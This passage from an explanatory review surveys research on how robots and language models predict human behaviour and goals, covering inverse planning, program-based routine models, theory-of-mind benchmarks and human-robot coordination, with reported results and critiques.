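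With $a=0.2$, $c=1$ and $k=1$, the predicted braking is 0.2. If the driver braked by 0.5, the rate is −0.12, so backpropagation adjusts the network to raise $k$. Engineers can also measure the error in the robot's own plan and pass it back through both optimisations. The network then learns most from the forecasting errors that change the plan, which reduces objective mismatch.

The designer no longer has to choose one set of weights for every driver and road. But the rate is zero when $a=0$, so training still needs recordings of interaction. The network can also output a different $k$ for each scene, which lets it fit any amount of braking. The model may then need as much data as a black-box one, as Laidlaw and Dragan warn about high-capacity rewards.

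Under covariate shift, such as in an unfamiliar city, the network may output a poor value of $k$. But as long as $k$ is positive, the model still predicts that the driver will brake harder the further the robot moves in, which a network that predicts braking directly may not. Lidard and colleagues object that learning an equilibrium end to end fixes the balance between the task and the data during training, whereas an engineer can adjust $\lambda$ while the robot is in use.

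### Writing a routine as a program

All of these methods assume that a designer or a network can express what people want as an objective function. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption for everyday routines. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could explain what a person has done so far, then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and combines their predictions.

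Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and divides the remaining $\epsilon$ equally among the others. With six possible actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. Each wrong prediction therefore makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that predicted correctly.

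The main tests used a grid world where a player moves around walls and carries coloured blocks. ROTE received about 20 steps of play and predicted the next several actions. The table shows each method's accuracy with whichever of three small language models worked best for it.

| Method | Scripted players | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Programs (ROTE) | 52% | 33% |
| Asking the language model for the next action | 34% | 18% |
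| Inferring goals and beliefs (AutoToM) | 20% | 16% |

ROTE also did significantly better than a behaviour-cloned network trained on roughly 45,000 actions by the scripted players. The comparison with AutoToM, which infers goals, is less convincing. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, whereas guessing at random among six actions is right 17 per cent of the time. The zeros suggest that AutoToM wasn't producing usable answers, so they are weak evidence about whether inferring goals is a good idea.

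Jha and colleagues describe ROTE's accuracy as human-level, based on a comparison with 25 people who made the same kind of predictions. But the human players whose actions were predicted had been asked to follow ten set routines, such as patrolling the edge of the grid, which suits a method that looks for routines. People still predicted some tasks much better than ROTE did, including one where the player moved all the pink blocks to a corner.

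The researchers tested ROTE under a form of covariate shift. They gave it 20 steps of a scripted player's behavior, then moved the player to a new grid and kept the same programs. ROTE's accuracy fell, but it still beat every baseline. It also did best in a household simulator at predicting which of 19 tools an agent controlled by a language model would use next.

A program can represent behaviour that no simple reward explains. Swamy and colleagues' panicking driver, which stops whenever a car gets too close behind, would take only a few lines of code. A program could also describe how a driver reacts to a robot, but the human tests had only one player on the grid, so they provide no evidence about such reactions. Jha and colleagues also leave continuous control, which a car would need, to future work.

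### Checking a language model's guesses with a planner

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) also uses programs, but to describe what a person is trying to achieve. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, takes one to three demonstrations and proposes programs that state the task's goals, their order and any constraints. A planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstrated behavior would be if the person were doing the task it describes. The vision-language model uses these scores to propose better programs.

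The score depends on what else the person could have done. A detour is evidence of an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available. Similarly, suppose that only 2 per cent of the otherwise efficient ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout. A demonstration in which the mug stays upright is then 50 times as likely if the task requires it to as if the demonstrator didn't care.

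The researchers tested the method on 35 simulated tasks, such as moving all the red objects to one corner, with new objects and layouts in each test. On mainly spatial tasks, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time with three demonstrations, compared with 22 per cent when the language model relied on its own judgement. With one demonstration, the figures were 30 and 19 per cent. On harder tasks that involved conditions or counting, they were 24 and 14 per cent with three demonstrations.

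In tests with a real robot arm on four longer tasks, the method identified the right task in three. Its plans for new scenes succeeded 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scoring, the success rate after three demonstrations was only 10 per cent. These figures are for plans checked in reconstructed scenes, and the physical arm also missed or dropped some objects. Zandonati and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning usually needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, but they didn't include it in their comparison.

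This is fairly strong evidence that planning can correct a language model's guesses about goals, and that the result carries over to unfamiliar scenes. However, the robot learns a task to perform it. To plan around a person, it would also have to infer the person's goal while they are still acting.

### Letting a language model judge the likelihoods

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* uses a planner to calculate how likely a person's actions would be under each goal. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model both to propose possible preferences and to estimate how likely each action would be under each one. It then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates with ordinary arithmetic.

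In one test, a person walks past an open Mexican restaurant until they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to eat at the Chinese one. This suggests that they prefer Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method, using GPT-4o, gave this ranking a probability of 48 per cent out of 20 hypotheses. GPT-4o gave it 1 per cent when asked for the probabilities directly. Smaller models benefited most when the method did the arithmetic.

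A harder test used 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for an object and the model has to identify what they want.

| | All questions | Person has a false belief | Person has updated their belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-4 with the combined method | 68% | 47% | 80% |
| GPT-4 alone | 34% | 43% | 3% |

The method helped a great deal when the person had learned something new, but hardly at all when the person was mistaken. On the road, a merging robot most needs to understand the mistaken driver, who believes the next lane is empty when it isn't.

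Another risk of taking likelihoods from a language model is that they contain hidden assumptions about how rational people are. Suppose people make an inefficient move 20 per cent of the time, and a step towards the Japanese restaurant is efficient only for someone who wants Japanese food. If Japanese and Chinese food start out equally likely, one such step should raise the probability of Japanese to 80 per cent. If the language model's likelihoods imply that only 1 per cent of moves are inefficient, the same step would raise it to 99 per cent.

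In the restaurant tests, GPT-4o's conclusions correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal observer. But that observer assumes that people make random moves only 1 per cent of the time, and Gelpí and colleagues had no human data for the task. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o reasons well about nearly perfect planners, but it does not show whether GPT-4o judges real people correctly. Gelpí and colleagues also did not test the method with a robot or as part of a planner. They cite work by Ullman and by Shapira and colleagues in which small changes to theory-of-mind questions greatly reduced language models' accuracy.

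### Building with a partner whose goal is hidden

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm build a structure from nine pieces, and each has only a drawing of how it should look from their own side. For each drawing the person might have, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares this with what they did. Other language-model components choose the robot's moves and talk to the person, while ordinary code rejects physically impossible moves.

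Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. The reinforcement-learning version used two PPO policies that had trained with each other on many pairs of drawings.

| Robot | Average steps | People who finished | Trust afterwards (69 before the experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that infers the person's goal | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 85 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81 |
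| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57 |

The benefit of inferring the goal is uncertain with only five people. Even if all five had finished sooner with goal inference, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. The inference was also relatively easy, because the robot had only four possible drawings to choose between.

The failure of reinforcement learning is clearer, since four of the five people gave up in frustration. This may be partly because people could talk to the language-model robots, while the reinforcement-learning policy didn't take speech as input. But the policy also failed with a new partner in simulation. It finished every time in about five steps with the partner it had trained with, but never finished within 15 steps with a language model. This is covariate shift caused by a new partner, and it resembles what happened to self-play agents in the cooking game.

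Two language models working together finished only 6 of 10 simulated games, taking 12 steps on average. The same kind of robot succeeded with all five people in about half as many steps, so the people probably did much of the coordinating.
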